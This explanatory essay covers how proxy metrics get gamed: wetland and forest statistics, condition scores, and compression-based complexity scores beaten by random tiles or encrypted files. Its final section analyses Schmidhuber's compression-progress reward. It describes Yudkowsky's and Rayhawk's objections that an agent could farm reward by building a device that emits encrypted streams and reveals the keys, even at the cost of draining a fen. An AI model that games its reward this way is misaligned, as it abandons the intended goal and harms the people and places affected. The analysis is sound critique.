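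*Status and Trends of Wetlands in the Conterminous United States* (Lang, Ingebritsen and Griffin, 2024) reports the same kind of survey for 2009 to 2019. The table shows these results beside the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's figures for the earlier period, with some smaller categories combined.

| Change in area, thousands of acres | 1998–2004 | 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetated wetland | −528 | −670 |
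| Ponds | +695 | +455 |
| Other wetland without vegetation | +24 | +33 |
| Farmed wetland | not listed separately | −40 |
| All wetlands | +192 | −221 |

The columns are off by one because of rounding. "Vegetated wetland" covers swamps, marshes and shrubby wetlands, both freshwater and saltwater. The loss in the press release is slightly smaller because its figure for swamp and marsh also included beaches and tidal flats.

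In the first period, new ponds more than made up for the loss of vegetated wetland. Without them, total wetland area would have fallen by 504,000 acres instead of rising by 192,000. In the second period, the country lost 670,000 acres of marsh and swamp, but ponds made up for about two thirds of that loss in the total.

The net gain of 2006 was also much less certain than the separate changes in ponds and vegetated wetland. Its coefficient of variation in the survey was 89 percent, compared with 13 percent for the increase in ponds and 35 percent for the decrease in freshwater vegetated wetland. If the coefficient is the standard error divided by the estimate, the gain was only 1.1 standard errors above zero, and the true change may well have been a loss. The government therefore had good evidence that ponds were replacing marshes and swamps, but weak evidence that total wetland area had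 risen.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service defines a pond as open water of less than 20 acres. Many of the new ponds collected storm water, decorated housing developments or gave anglers somewhere to catch bass. Managers regularly removed the plants from some of them. The Service did not consider such ponds an equivalent replacement for vegetated wetland, and found that they seldom become vegetated wetland. Only 2 percent of the ponds that people created between 1986 and 1997 had done so by the next survey. Farm ponds accounted for more than half of the increase in ponds between 2009 and 2019, and natural ponds, such as beaver ponds and bog lakes, for only about a tenth.

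Most of the new pond area came from dry land, so a pond in one place offset the loss of a marsh in another. But Lang and colleagues also found that a net 106,000 acres changed directly from vegetated wetland to pond. Replacing a marsh with a pond of the same size leaves the national wetland total unchanged.

Ponds can provide some of the benefits of a marsh, such as reduced flooding, better water quality and habitat for many ducks. Most ducks that use both open water and marsh have had stable or growing populations, whereas saltmarsh and seaside sparrows, which depend heavily on vegetated wetland, have declined by more than 70 percent since 1980. This contrast is consistent with ponds being a poor substitute for marsh, but it does not prove that the loss of marsh caused the sparrows' decline, because other changes also affect birds.

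Comparing totals from separate surveys can produce a different error. The Service estimated 107.7 million acres of wetland in 2004 and 116.4 million in 2019, an apparent gain of 8.7 million acres. But the U.S. Department of the Interior reported a net loss of 62,300 acres from 2004 to 2009, and the next survey found a loss of 221,000 acres from 2009 to 2019. The discrepancy comes from revised estimates of the starting area. For the latest survey, analysts redrew many of the 2009 boundaries with better imagery and raised that year's total from just over 110 million acres to 116.7 million. They measured change against the revised figure, just as one would recalculate the baseline after splitting a frog species.

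### What counts as a forest

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) compiles the most widely used forest statistics. It defines forest as land of more than 0.5 hectares with trees taller than 5 metres and a canopy cover of more than 10 percent, or with trees able to reach these thresholds where they stand. Land used mainly for farming or urban purposes does not qualify, even if it has enough trees. The definition therefore includes timber and rubber plantations, as well as land that a forestry company has just cleared if trees are expected to grow back, normally within five years. It excludes orchards, oil-palm plantations and city parks.

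If a company fells 1,000 hectares of old rainforest and plants oil palm, the country has to report a loss of 1,000 hectares of forest. If the company plants eucalyptus for paper instead, the reported forest area stays the same, even while the ground is bare, because rainforest and eucalyptus plantations both count as forest.

FAO publishes separate figures for naturally regenerating and planted forest. UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025) summarizes the latest Global Forest Resources Assessment. Forests cover 4.14 billion hectares, of which 3.83 billion regenerate naturally and 312 million are planted. Naturally regenerating forest has shrunk by 324 million hectares since 1990, while planted forest has grown in every region.

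Total forest area understates the loss of natural forest because it includes planted forest. Total forest area fell by 4.12 million hectares a year between 2015 and 2025, but Daily Sabah's *Türkiye ranks among top nations increasing forest coverage* reports a net loss of 6.97 million hectares a year for naturally regenerating forest. The difference of 2.85 million hectares is the growth of planted forest, which offset 41 percent of the natural loss. In the 1990s, total forest area fell by 10.7 million hectares a year and natural forest by 13.8 million, so planting offset 22 percent. The loss of natural forest has therefore slowed by about half, but the total overstates the improvement, at 61 percent.

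A government can report progress towards a tree-cover target while native forest shrinks. Hua, Wang, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Tree plantations displacing native forests*, used satellite images and household interviews to study a region of southwestern China. Between 2000 and 2015, tree cover there grew by 32 percent, entirely because people turned cropland into plantations, while native forest shrank by 6.6 percent.

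Even the figure for naturally regenerating forest includes much forest that has grown back after logging or farming. Only about 1.18 billion hectares of the world's forest is primary forest, meaning native forest without clear signs of human activity. If loggers cut an ancient forest and young trees of the same species seed themselves on the site, the area of naturally regenerating forest does not change.

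### Broad categories and deliberate gaming

Some environmental and hunting groups accused the government of misleading Americans with the 2006 announcement (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2006). In ENR's *Wetlands Report Sees Acreage Gain*, Julie Sibbing of the National Wildlife Federation called the data "greatly manipulated and misread".

There is little evidence of manipulation. The definition of wetland that includes ponds dates from 1979, nine years before anyone proposed "no net loss" as a national goal. The Service had used it in every previous survey of this kind, including those that found heavy losses. By Goodman's test of entrenchment, the category is respectable because scientists used it before a political target depended on it. Changing the definition in 2006 would have made the new survey hard to compare with the old ones. The Service considered leaving out golf-course ponds but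 decided against it, because judging the quality of each wetland would have required a much larger study. It also published the area of ponds for anyone who wanted to subtract it.

It is fairer to say that officials misread the total. They presented it as progress towards a goal meant to save swamps and marshes, although the same survey showed that these were still disappearing. But the people who dug the ponds, including those on golf courses, mostly wanted irrigation, drainage or fishing, and were not trying to improve the national wetland statistic.

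The motive is stronger where an individual permit depends on replacement. Under the Clean Water Act, a developer who destroys a wetland may have to create another in compensation, and has a reason to prefer whichever kind is cheapest to build. Dahl's survey cites research from 1993 showing that most of the projects the government required were ponds with a fringe of marsh, and a later study that found open ponds used to replace various types of wetland in Oregon, California and Washington. These findings are evidence that the permit system let people exchange one type for another. They are weaker evidence of gaming, since a developer may have built a pond because the regulator asked for one, or because an attempt to grow a marsh failed.

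FAO has similar reasons for a broad definition. Its assessment covers 236 countries and areas, and a common definition lets it add up their figures. It asks national correspondents to explain how they reclassified their data, and reviewers check the reports. Because countries may revise their earlier figures, FAO warns against comparing one assessment with another and publishes a new series going back to 1990 each time. These precautions protect against false gains like the one that appears when someone compares the wetland totals for 2004 and 2019.

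One of the indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals is total forest area as a share of land area. A government can raise this number by planting eucalyptus, and it nominates the correspondents who supply the data. The global figures are consistent with governments responding to that incentive, but equally consistent with companies planting trees because timber is profitable. The Chinese study shows that plantations displaced native forest, but not that anyone planted them to disguise the loss.

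### Separate floors and no exchange

The easiest fix is to set a floor for each subtotal that matters. In the preface to the survey by Lang and colleagues, Deb Haaland, then Secretary of the Interior, called for "no net loss" of vegetated wetlands. This rule needs no new data, and the country would have failed it in both periods, including the one whose result was celebrated. An equivalent rule for forests would set a floor for naturally regenerating forest, without counting plantations.

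Dividing the categories further and setting a floor for every type of wetland can still give misleading results, as the 1998–2004 survey shows. Forested wetland increased by 548,000 acres, so the country would have met a floor for it. But the entire increase came from wetland shrubs and young trees that had grown past 20 feet, the height at which the Service reclassifies them as forest. Meanwhile, a net 299,000 acres of forested wetland had become dry land. Shrub wetland shrank by 901,000 acres, largely because of the same growth, so the country would have failed a floor for shrubs.

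Dividing wetlands more finely also makes the estimates less reliable. Between 2009 and 2019, logging and regrowth moved about 3.7 million acres between forest, shrub and marsh. These movements cancel out in the figure for all vegetated wetland, which has a coefficient of variation of only 8 percent, compared with 160 percent for freshwater marsh and 207 percent for shrub wetland. A court could not tell from these data whether marsh or shrub wetland had declined. "Vegetated wetland" works fairly well as the category for a floor because it is broad enough for land to stay in it as trees are cut and grow back, but narrow enough to exclude cheap substitutes such as ponds.

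National floors are also weak because the surveys appear years after the damage. A rule against exchanging one type of wetland for another can apply to each permit, so that a developer who fills an acre of marsh has to create an acre of marsh and can't create ponds instead. Lang and colleagues recommend replacing each type of wetland with the same type where possible. Partial credit based on similarity, in the spirit of the Leinster–Cobbold measure, would only change how much pond the developer has to dig. If an acre of pond counted as a quarter of an acre of marsh, a developer could still replace each acre of marsh with four acres of pond.

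A ban on exchanging one habitat type for another gives an attacker more reason to exploit the boundary between types. Suppose a pond counts as marsh once plants cover 30 percent of it. A developer can then plant reeds along the edge until they cover 30 percent, and the open water in the middle counts as marsh too. Regulators could reduce the problem by counting only the planted part. But they would still accept a few years' growth of reeds in exchange for a marsh that might be thousands of years old, unless they defined the protected marsh by its history as well as its present features.

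### Scoring the condition of a site

Weighting area by a condition score accounts for quality as well as size. The "habitat hectares" method, which Parkes, Newell and Cheal proposed in 2003 for the Australian state of Victoria, multiplies a site's area by a score that compares the site with a benchmark for its type of vegetation. A young plantation would count for much less than an old forest of the same size. But the benchmark is difficult to choose, and there is no worldwide standard. In FAO's *Global Forest Resources Assessments*, the forestry officer Anssi Pekkarinen says forest degradation is hard to monitor largely because it has no commonly agreed definition.

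A simplified score shows how an owner could exploit the choice. Suppose the score is the number of large trees per hectare divided by a benchmark of 20 for wet forest or 12 for dry forest, capped at 1. An owner has 100 hectares with 12 large trees per hectare, which an ecologist could defend calling either wet or dry forest. As wet forest, the site scores $12/20=0.6$ and is worth $100\times0.6=60$ units. The owner then persuades the assessor to call it dry forest, which raises the score to 1 and the value to 100 units. The owner can now clear 40 hectares and still have 60 units, although the remaining forest has not improved.

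Recalculating the baseline would expose this, because the site would have started with 100 units under the new label. Recalculation would not help if the owner were allowed to clear one site and restore another. The owner could have the first site assessed as wet forest, so that clearing all 100 hectares would count as a loss of only 60 units. If an assessor called the second site dry forest, restoring 60 hectares there to the same density of large trees would offset the whole loss.

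An authority can block both schemes by mapping forest types from soil and rainfall before anyone applies for a permit, and by forbidding owners to exchange one type for another. The owner would then have to keep the large trees or grow others like them. But since the score counts only large trees, the owner could still clear every shrub, sapling and fallen log from the site without losing any units.

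## Random noise and encrypted data under complexity measures

The forest owner could clear the shrubs without lowering the score because it counted only large trees. An authority could avoid deciding what to count by photographing the whole site and scoring it by the size of the compressed image file. A living habitat has far more detail than a car park, so its file is much larger, but an image of random noise produces a larger file than either.

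### A fen in eight million bits

Suppose a drone photographs a square kilometre of fen, a kind of peat wetland, and records a shade of grey from 0 to 255 for each square metre. That gives a million values of 8 bits each, or 8 million bits. The authority compresses the record with gzip, a common program that shortens files by exploiting repeated patterns and frequent values and can restore the original exactly. Suppose the result is 5 million bits, which the authority makes the minimum score.

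A site paved in a single shade of grey would score only about 8,000 bits. A crystalline pattern, such as a chequerboard of black and white slabs, would score almost as low, because gzip can keep referring back to the same few slabs.

Suppose a developer bulldozes the fen and covers the site with square tiles a metre wide, each in a randomly chosen shade. The photograph of the tiles hardly compresses, so the site scores about 8 million bits, 60 percent more than the living fen. At 8 bits per square metre, 62.5 hectares of random tiles would be enough to match the fen's 5 million bits, and the other 37.5 hectares could become a plain grey car park.

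### Why a better compressor does not help

The tiles would beat any other lossless compressor too. Such a program has to turn different files into different outputs, or it could not restore them. There are $2^n$ possible records of $n$ bits, but only $2^{n-c}-1$ strings with fewer than $n-c$ bits. The share of records that a compressor can shorten by more than $c$ bits is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^{n-c}-1}{2^n}<2^{-c}.$$

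Bédard's notes give the same bound for Kolmogorov complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats the gap between a string's length and its complexity as a test of randomness, since a large gap almost never arises by chance. For the random tiles, the probability of saving more than 100 bits is below $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$.

Compression shortened the fen's record by 3 million bits, so the record belongs to a tiny fraction of the pictures the drone could take. Almost all the others look like static and would score higher. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, note that Shannon entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and the entropy used in physics are all highest for random objects. They argue that a measure of complexity should be low for both random and simple objects.

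### Random, pseudorandom and encrypted records

The developer could draw the shades from a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise, or generate them with a short program. An encrypted photograph of the fen would look just as random. Gzip gives all three records the same score, but their Kolmogorov complexities are very different. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the program that generates the shades, or encrypts the photograph, is 20,000 bits long and uses a 256-bit secret number.

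| Record | Kolmogorov complexity, bits | Compressed size, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey site | under 1,000 | about 8,000 |
| Living fen | at most about 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Truly random tiles | about 8,000,000 | about 8,000,000 |
| Pseudorandom tiles | at most about 20,000 | about 8,000,000 |
| Encrypted photograph of the fen | at most about 5,020,000 | about 8,000,000 |

Truly random tiles score highest in both columns, so even someone who could calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly would have to rank them above the fen.

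*Pseudorandom data* come from a short program and a short random input, the *seed*, but no efficient test can tell them from random data. Cryptographers define a *pseudorandom generator* $G$ as a function that stretches a seed $s$ of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits, such that for every efficient test $D$ the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible, where $u$ is a truly random string of $n$ bits. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of $k$. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $k$.

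A compressor is such a test. If gzip shortened the output of a generator by 100 bits even one time in a thousand, an auditor could run gzip on a file of unknown origin and take a saving that large as evidence that the file was pseudorandom. This would break the generator, because truly random files almost never shrink that much. *Incompressiblity and Next-Block Pseudoentropy* (Haitner, Mazor and Silbak, 2022) accordingly treats it as immediate that no efficient scheme can compress $k$ pseudorandom bits to much less than $k$ bits on average.

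Pseudorandom tiles are therefore a good example of proxy structure that is easy to produce. The developer can store the whole design as a 256-bit seed and regenerate the shade of any tile that breaks. Kolmogorov complexity would expose the design, because the tiles score at most about 20,000 bits. But no program can calculate it for every string. In practice, an auditor would need the seed to prove that these tiles have a short program, because trying all $2^{256}$ possible seeds would take too long.

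Encryption can use the same kind of generator. In a *stream cipher*, the program stretches a secret key into pseudorandom bits and flips each bit of the photograph whose corresponding pseudorandom bit is 1. Anyone with the key can flip the bits back, but to anyone else the encrypted file looks like noise, even if the photograph shows a plain grey car park.

Write $x$ for the original record, $k$ for the key and $E_k(x)$ for the encrypted record. One way to produce the encrypted record is to run the shortest program for $x$ and then encrypt the result, so

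$$K(E_k(x))\le K(x)+|k|+C,$$

where $|k|$ is the length of the key and $C$ is the length of the encryption program, including the instructions that join the parts together. For the fen this gives at most $5{,}000{,}000+256+20{,}000=5{,}020{,}256$ bits. Decryption gives the same inequality in the other direction, with a similar constant, so encryption can't reduce the complexity by much either. As Finzi and colleagues point out, no deterministic transformation can meaningfully increase the Kolmogorov complexity of an object. Yet the compressed size of this file rises from 5 million bits to 8 million.

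The inequality is useful only if the key is short. A *one-time pad* uses a truly random key as long as the message, here 8 million bits. The upper limit is then above 13 million bits, and the encrypted photograph really is random.

The figure rises to 8 million bits only if someone encrypts the original photograph before the authority measures it. If the authority compressed the photograph before encrypting it, the encrypted file would have 5 million bits, and compressing it again would not shorten it.

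### Keeping the file and deleting the key

Encryption allows an attack that doesn't require the developer to lay any tiles. Suppose the authority calculates the score from a file that the landowner keeps, and lets landowners encrypt their files so that collectors can't find rare orchids. If the owner encrypts the photograph of the fen, drains the fen and deletes the key, the file still scores 8 million bits.

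The owner has destroyed the protected referent, and nobody can read the photograph of it. If the owner used a one-time pad, the photograph cannot be recovered, because for every possible picture of the same size there is a key that would produce it from this file. With a 256-bit key, somebody with unlimited time could still recover the photograph by trying every key, so the encrypted file keeps its Kolmogorov complexity even though the photograph is useless to everyone. A rule that set a minimum Kolmogorov complexity of 4.9 million bits would stop the developer from laying pseudorandom tiles but could still allow the owner to delete the key.

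The authority can block this attack by keeping a copy of the key and decrypting the file before scoring it. That would protect the photograph, but the owner could still drain the fen and keep submitting the old picture. The authority could instead send its own drone every year, but the owner could then cover the ground with random tiles, which would also score well from the air.

### What pseudorandomness assumes

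The counting argument for truly random tiles is a theorem, so it needs no unproved assumption. Pseudorandom tiles and short-key encryption depend on the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

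Haitner and colleagues proved that if one-way functions did not exist, any source of data that an efficient program can sample would have an efficient compressor whose output was, on average, at most about two bits longer than the source's entropy. The developer's pseudorandom tiles have 256 bits of entropy, one for each bit of the seed, so they could be compressed to about 258 bits on average. That compressor would be specific to the developer's generator, though, and the theorem doesn't show that a single program could recognise every kind of fake noise.

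In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kolmogorov complexity with a limit on running time is hard to compute for random strings, at least some of the time. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* describes secure cryptography as depending on one of the oldest questions in computational complexity. An authority that could reliably tell noise that a short, fast program can generate from noise that no such program can generate could also break a great deal of encryption.

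One-way functions can exist only if P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient method of solution. This may not be enough, because cryptography needs problems that are hard for typical inputs as well as for the worst ones. Neither attack needs *public-key* encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open channel and requires stronger assumptions. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* discusses Impagliazzo's suggestion that public-key encryption may be impossible. Even if it is, a landowner could encrypt a photograph with a secret key and delete the key.

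In October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in their blog *Computational Complexity*, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, is false. Aaronson's *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, which is less than exponential but much more than polynomial. P versus NP therefore remains open, and the result breaks no pseudorandom generator, although security estimates that relied on the hypothesis lose their support. Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result was not a security threat but that extensions of it might require stronger encryption.

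The security of any particular cipher is a further assumption. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude could find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, as well as errors in the software that implements them. One target was HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. If someone broke the developer's generator in a similar way, the developer could switch to another generator or to coin tosses.

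### Rewarding small files instead

If noise scores too high, a designer might reverse the sign and reward smaller files. The drained and paved site, at 8,000 bits, would then be the best outcome, and the fen would score minus 5 million. An agent with this reward would have a reason to remove all of the fen's reeds.

A target in the middle is no better. Suppose the authority requires the score to stay within 1 percent of the fen's original 5 million bits, so that pure noise and plain grey both fail. The developer's mixture of 62.5 hectares of random tiles and 37.5 hectares of car park meets the target almost exactly. Because file size adds up across the site, a developer can combine the two to reach any score between the extremes without any living plants. A better measure would have to give a low score to noise, to uniformity and to mixtures of the two.

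### Effective complexity and sophistication

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed *effective complexity* in the 1990s to separate an object's regularities from its accidents. An observer describes the object as a typical member of an *ensemble*, a set of possible objects with a probability for each. The effective complexity is the length of the shortest description of that ensemble. Random tiles are typical of the ensemble "every shade equally likely", which takes very few bits to describe. The description for a plain grey site is also short, because it only has to specify the shade. A fen may need a long description of how sedges, pools and peat usually fit together, but the exact position of each sedge is an accident and adds nothing to the effective complexity.

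The weak point of effective complexity is the choice of ensemble. The philosopher James McAllister argued in 2003 that the effective complexity of a set of observations depends on the interests of whoever studies it, because different investigators may treat different patterns as regular. A developer who wanted to drain the pools could hire an ecologist who studies sedges and treats the position of water as incidental. Draining the pools would then leave the effective complexity unchanged as long as the sedges survived.

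*Sophistication*, which goes back to Kolmogorov, tries to remove this choice. A *model* of a record $x$ is a set $S$ of records that includes $x$. One can specify $x$ in two parts, with a program that lists the members of $S$ and a number that picks out $x$ from the list. The first part takes $K(S)$ bits and the second takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. Aaronson and colleagues give the definition

$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x)=\min\{K(S): x\in S,\; K(S)+\log_2|S|\le K(x)+c\}.$$

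The condition admits only models whose two-part description is within $c$ bits of the shortest possible description of $x$. Suppose the fen's best description uses 200,000 bits for rules about fens and 4.8 million bits to pick out this one. If no admissible model is shorter, the fen's sophistication is 200,000 bits. For random tiles, the set of all possible records is an admissible model, and a very short program can list it. For a plain grey site, the set containing only that record is admissible and also takes very few bits to describe. The developer's mixture of tiles and car park has a very short model too, so it fails under sophistication, although it passed the file-size rule.

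If the rule used sophistication, the owner who encrypted the photograph and deleted the key would again satisfy it. Encrypting every record in the fen's model $S$ with the same key gives a model of the encrypted photograph. This model has as many members as $S$, and its description is longer by only the key and the encryption program. Someone who found the best model for the encrypted file would therefore give it about the same sophistication as the original photograph, as long as $c$ is large enough to cover those extra bits.

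Aaronson and colleagues report that a slight increase in $c$ can make the sophistication of some strings fall from nearly their full length to almost nothing. One remedy, *coarse sophistication*, removes the need to choose $c$ by adding it to the sophistication and taking the lowest total over all values of $c$.

Sophistication also cannot be computed in general, and it is harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity. Every smaller compressed file gives a better upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, but estimating sophistication requires searching simultaneously for the best model and the best way to pick out $x$ from it. The three researchers tried an existing algorithm that builds a codebook for a file and uses the codebook's size as the estimate. Their version produced noisy results with no clear trend.

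A more basic problem is that the measure gives low scores to almost everything that a simple random process produces. If a short program uses random numbers, the set $S$ of outputs about as probable as the one that occurred can be described with only the program and a few dozen bits for the level of probability. If such a program could simulate the physics and chance events that led from a simple starting point to a fen, the fen's sophistication would be hardly higher than that of the tiles. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to construct one uses a rather exotic mathematical argument. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that limiting the programs' running time could avoid the problem, and epiplexity uses such a limit.

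### The coffee model

For their experiments, Aaronson and colleagues chose a measure they could calculate, which they call *apparent complexity*. They blur a picture to remove random detail and then measure the compressed size of the blurred picture.

The researchers tested apparent complexity on a cup of coffee, simulated as a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step the program swaps two neighbouring cells with different contents. The compressed size of the full grid kept rising as the liquids mixed. To measure apparent complexity, the researchers replaced each cell with the average of the cells around it, sorted the averages into three bands (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the result. This score rose while tendrils of cream spread through the cup and fell again once the mixture was even. Its peak was roughly proportional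 to the width of the grid, whereas the peak compressed size of the full grid was proportional to the number of cells.

A second version of the model showed how easily the encoding can create complexity. Here each particle of cream moves independently, and any number of particles can share a cell. The score again rose and fell, although the researchers proved that the blurred picture should always have a short description. The rise came from the three bands, because where the average lay close to the border between two bands, small fluctuations pushed cells back and forth across it, and gzip had to record every crossing. When the researchers used seven bands and corrected cells that differed slightly from most of their row, the rise almost disappeared for the independent particles but remained for the cup with swaps.

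Blurring works against the developer's original tiles. Suppose the authority divides the fen into squares 10 metres wide, averages the 100 values in each, and sorts the averages into dark, medium and light. Averages of 100 random shades cluster around 127.5, with a standard deviation of about 7.4. The medium band runs from 85 to 170, so practically every square is medium, and the tiled site scores almost as low as a car park.

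The developer can respond with larger tiles, making each 10-metre square dark, medium or light at random, so that the blur leaves the pattern intact. Each of the 10,000 squares needs $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, so the site has an apparent complexity of about 15,850 bits. A living fen almost certainly scores less, because its neighbouring squares resemble each other and the counting argument also applies to blurred pictures. The authority could score the site at several levels of blur, but a computer can also generate a pattern that is random at several scales.

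Someone also has to choose the blur. Aaronson and colleagues accept that the choice can look arbitrary, but argue that there are physical reasons for averaging over nearby points, since particles interact with their neighbours and people see large features more easily than small ones. This is a good reason to average over squares instead of scattered points, but it doesn't determine how large the squares should be. With 10-metre squares, a developer could remove every sundew and dragonfly from the fen without affecting the score, because each is too small to change the average shade of a square.

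Another measure that they discuss, *light-cone complexity*, needs no blurring. It measures how much information a point's past gives about its future, counting only events that could have influenced the point or that it could influence. A uniform site scores zero because there is nothing to predict, and so does a screen of flickering static, because its past gives no information about its future. But Aaronson and colleagues found that fully mixed coffee scores high if only one particle moves at each step, because the random arrangement hardly changes between steps. The developer's tiles change even more slowly. Each random tile's current shade predicts its shade next year almost perfectly, whereas the plants of a living fen grow, spread and die back, so the tiles may well score higher than the fen.

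## Rewarding an agent for learning to compress its observations

Rewarding large files favours noise, and rewarding small ones favours a car park. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward that avoids both problems by paying for *improvement* in compression. The agent that Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of this history. Each time it finds one, it earns a reward equal to the number of bits saved. If $h$ is the history so far and $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits that $h$ takes up under the compression program $p$, the reward is

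$$r = C(p_{\text{old}},h)-C(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

The agent has to test both programs on the same history, so collecting more data does not count as progress in itself.

The agent earns a reward only from data with a regularity that it doesn't yet know but can learn. If its camera is in a dark room, it soon compresses the history to almost nothing and has nothing left to gain. It also gains nothing from a camera pointed at white noise, because it can never compress that history. The same is true of random tiles, however long it studies them. If it started with the raw photograph of the fen and learned to compress it as well as gzip does, it would earn 3 million bits.

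Schmidhuber hoped that this one drive would produce science, art, music and humour. Newton's law of gravity takes little code and compresses many records of falling apples, so an agent that discovered it would earn a large reward. Listeners prefer songs they haven't just heard ten times, but not songs so strange that they can't find a pattern in them. Schmidhuber also recalls seeing an idiotic grin on his own face in the mirror whenever he improved at juggling.

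He presents compression progress as a form of curiosity that designers could combine with ordinary rewards for useful work, for example by adding the two. He assumes that explaining the past better helps an agent reach its other goals, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

### Yudkowsky's encrypted stream

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit on 3 October 2009, and The New Atlantis (2009) live-blogged the talk. In the question period, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the agent could earn more reward by building a device than by doing science. The device would encrypt a perfectly regular stream, such as an endless row of ones, and later reveal the key.

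Suppose the device encrypts a string of 8 million ones, using a 256-bit key and the 20,000-bit encryption program from the fen example, and emits the result. The stream looks like noise to the agent, so it stores all 8 million bits. Once it has the key and has worked out the program, it can replace them with about 20,000 bits. Its reward is about 7.98 million bits, more than twice what it could earn from the photograph of the fen.

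Adding up the rewards over the agent's whole life shows that hardly anything could pay better. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\sum r = A-F,$$

where $A$ is the total number of bits that the agent needed to store each observation when it arrived, and $F$ is the size of the whole history after all the learning. If the agent stores unpredictable data as they are, $A$ cannot exceed the number of bits that its sensors take in. The ideal history therefore looks random on arrival and turns out to contain almost nothing. Yudkowsky's device produces exactly this, and pays nearly one bit for every bit observed.

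The agent gets bored with a pattern once it knows it and receives no further reward, so the device uses a new key for every 8 million bits. Whether the agent gets a reward for the second batch depends on the compressor. In Schmidhuber's basic version, the compressor is a program that reproduces one particular history, so the agent has to add each new key to it and gets a reward of nearly 8 million bits every time. A more general compressor might already include a rule to try every number in the history as a key. The old version of the compressor would then decode the second batch as well as the new version does, and the agent would record no progress. To keep rewarding the agent, the device would have to switch to an unfamiliar cipher, which would reduce the reward by perhaps 20,000 bits out of 8 million.

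*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a world with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise, so the best policy is to open the next unopened red box. In these terms, Yudkowsky's agent builds a factory for red boxes. If the factory needs the land the fen occupies, an ordinary penalty for draining the fen may not help, because the reward from the device's first batch exceeds even a penalty of a million bits.

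### Rayhawk's sequence and the price of running time

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) publishes and analyses a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk raised in 2009. Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a seed of $n$ bits into a sequence of $2^n$ bits. The agent doesn't know the seed at first, so it needs about $2^n$ bits to store the sequence. It then looks up the seed and needs only about $n$ bits, plus a fixed number for the generator. Its reward is the number of bits saved, which is nearly $2^n$ and grows without limit as the seed gets longer. Yudkowsky's device is an example of this if it uses a stream cipher, because encrypting a row of ones then flips every bit of a pseudorandom sequence.

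Looks points out that the objection depends on how the agent counts running time. If only the length of the program matters, the agent doesn't need the seed. It can store the first $n$ bits or so of the sequence, together with a short program that runs the generator on every possible seed until the output matches those bits. The search takes astronomically long, but the program is hardly longer than the seed, so learning the seed saves almost nothing. This removes the objection, but an agent that could search through all programs without regard to running time would already have found the shortest description of everything it had seen, so it would have no progress left to make in science either.

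Schmidhuber had proposed a way of charging for time in 2002. His *speed prior* is a probability distribution that favours data which short, fast programs can produce. *Driven by Compression Progress* includes a cost with a similar trade-off, the length of the program plus the logarithm of its running time,

$$C(p,h)=l(p)+\log_2\tau(p,h),$$

so that halving the running time is worth one bit. The search through all seeds takes about $n2^n$ steps, and the logarithm of that is $n+\log_2 n$. Looks puts the agent's cost at about $n+\log_2 n$ before it learns the seed and about $n$ afterwards. The reward would then be only $\log_2 n$, or 10 bits for a seed of 1,000 bits.

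The table gives the values for $n=1{,}000$, excluding the fixed length of the generator and the search program. The last two totals are about 1,000 higher than the figures above because they include both storage and running time, but they still differ by 10 bits.

| How the agent stores the sequence | Bits stored | Logarithm of running time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole sequence | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 | about $2^{1000}$ |
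| First 1,000 bits, plus a search through all seeds | 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,010 |
| Seed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

An agent that can use the second method before it learns the seed therefore gains nothing from the seed if running time is not penalized, and very little if the penalty is logarithmic in running time.

Real agents can't use the second method unless the seed is short. None of them could search through the $2^{256}$ possible keys of Yudkowsky's device, so they would store all 8 million bits until the device revealed the key. The objection therefore still applies to them, and Looks acknowledges that Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with these limits.

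### Choosing which data count

Looks suggests giving different data different weights, so that an agent would earn no reward for progress on a pseudorandom sequence but would earn some for progress on books or pictures of human faces. He thinks human curiosity works this way, since people take a special interest in faces and relationships. He admits that the weighted principle is less elegant than the original.

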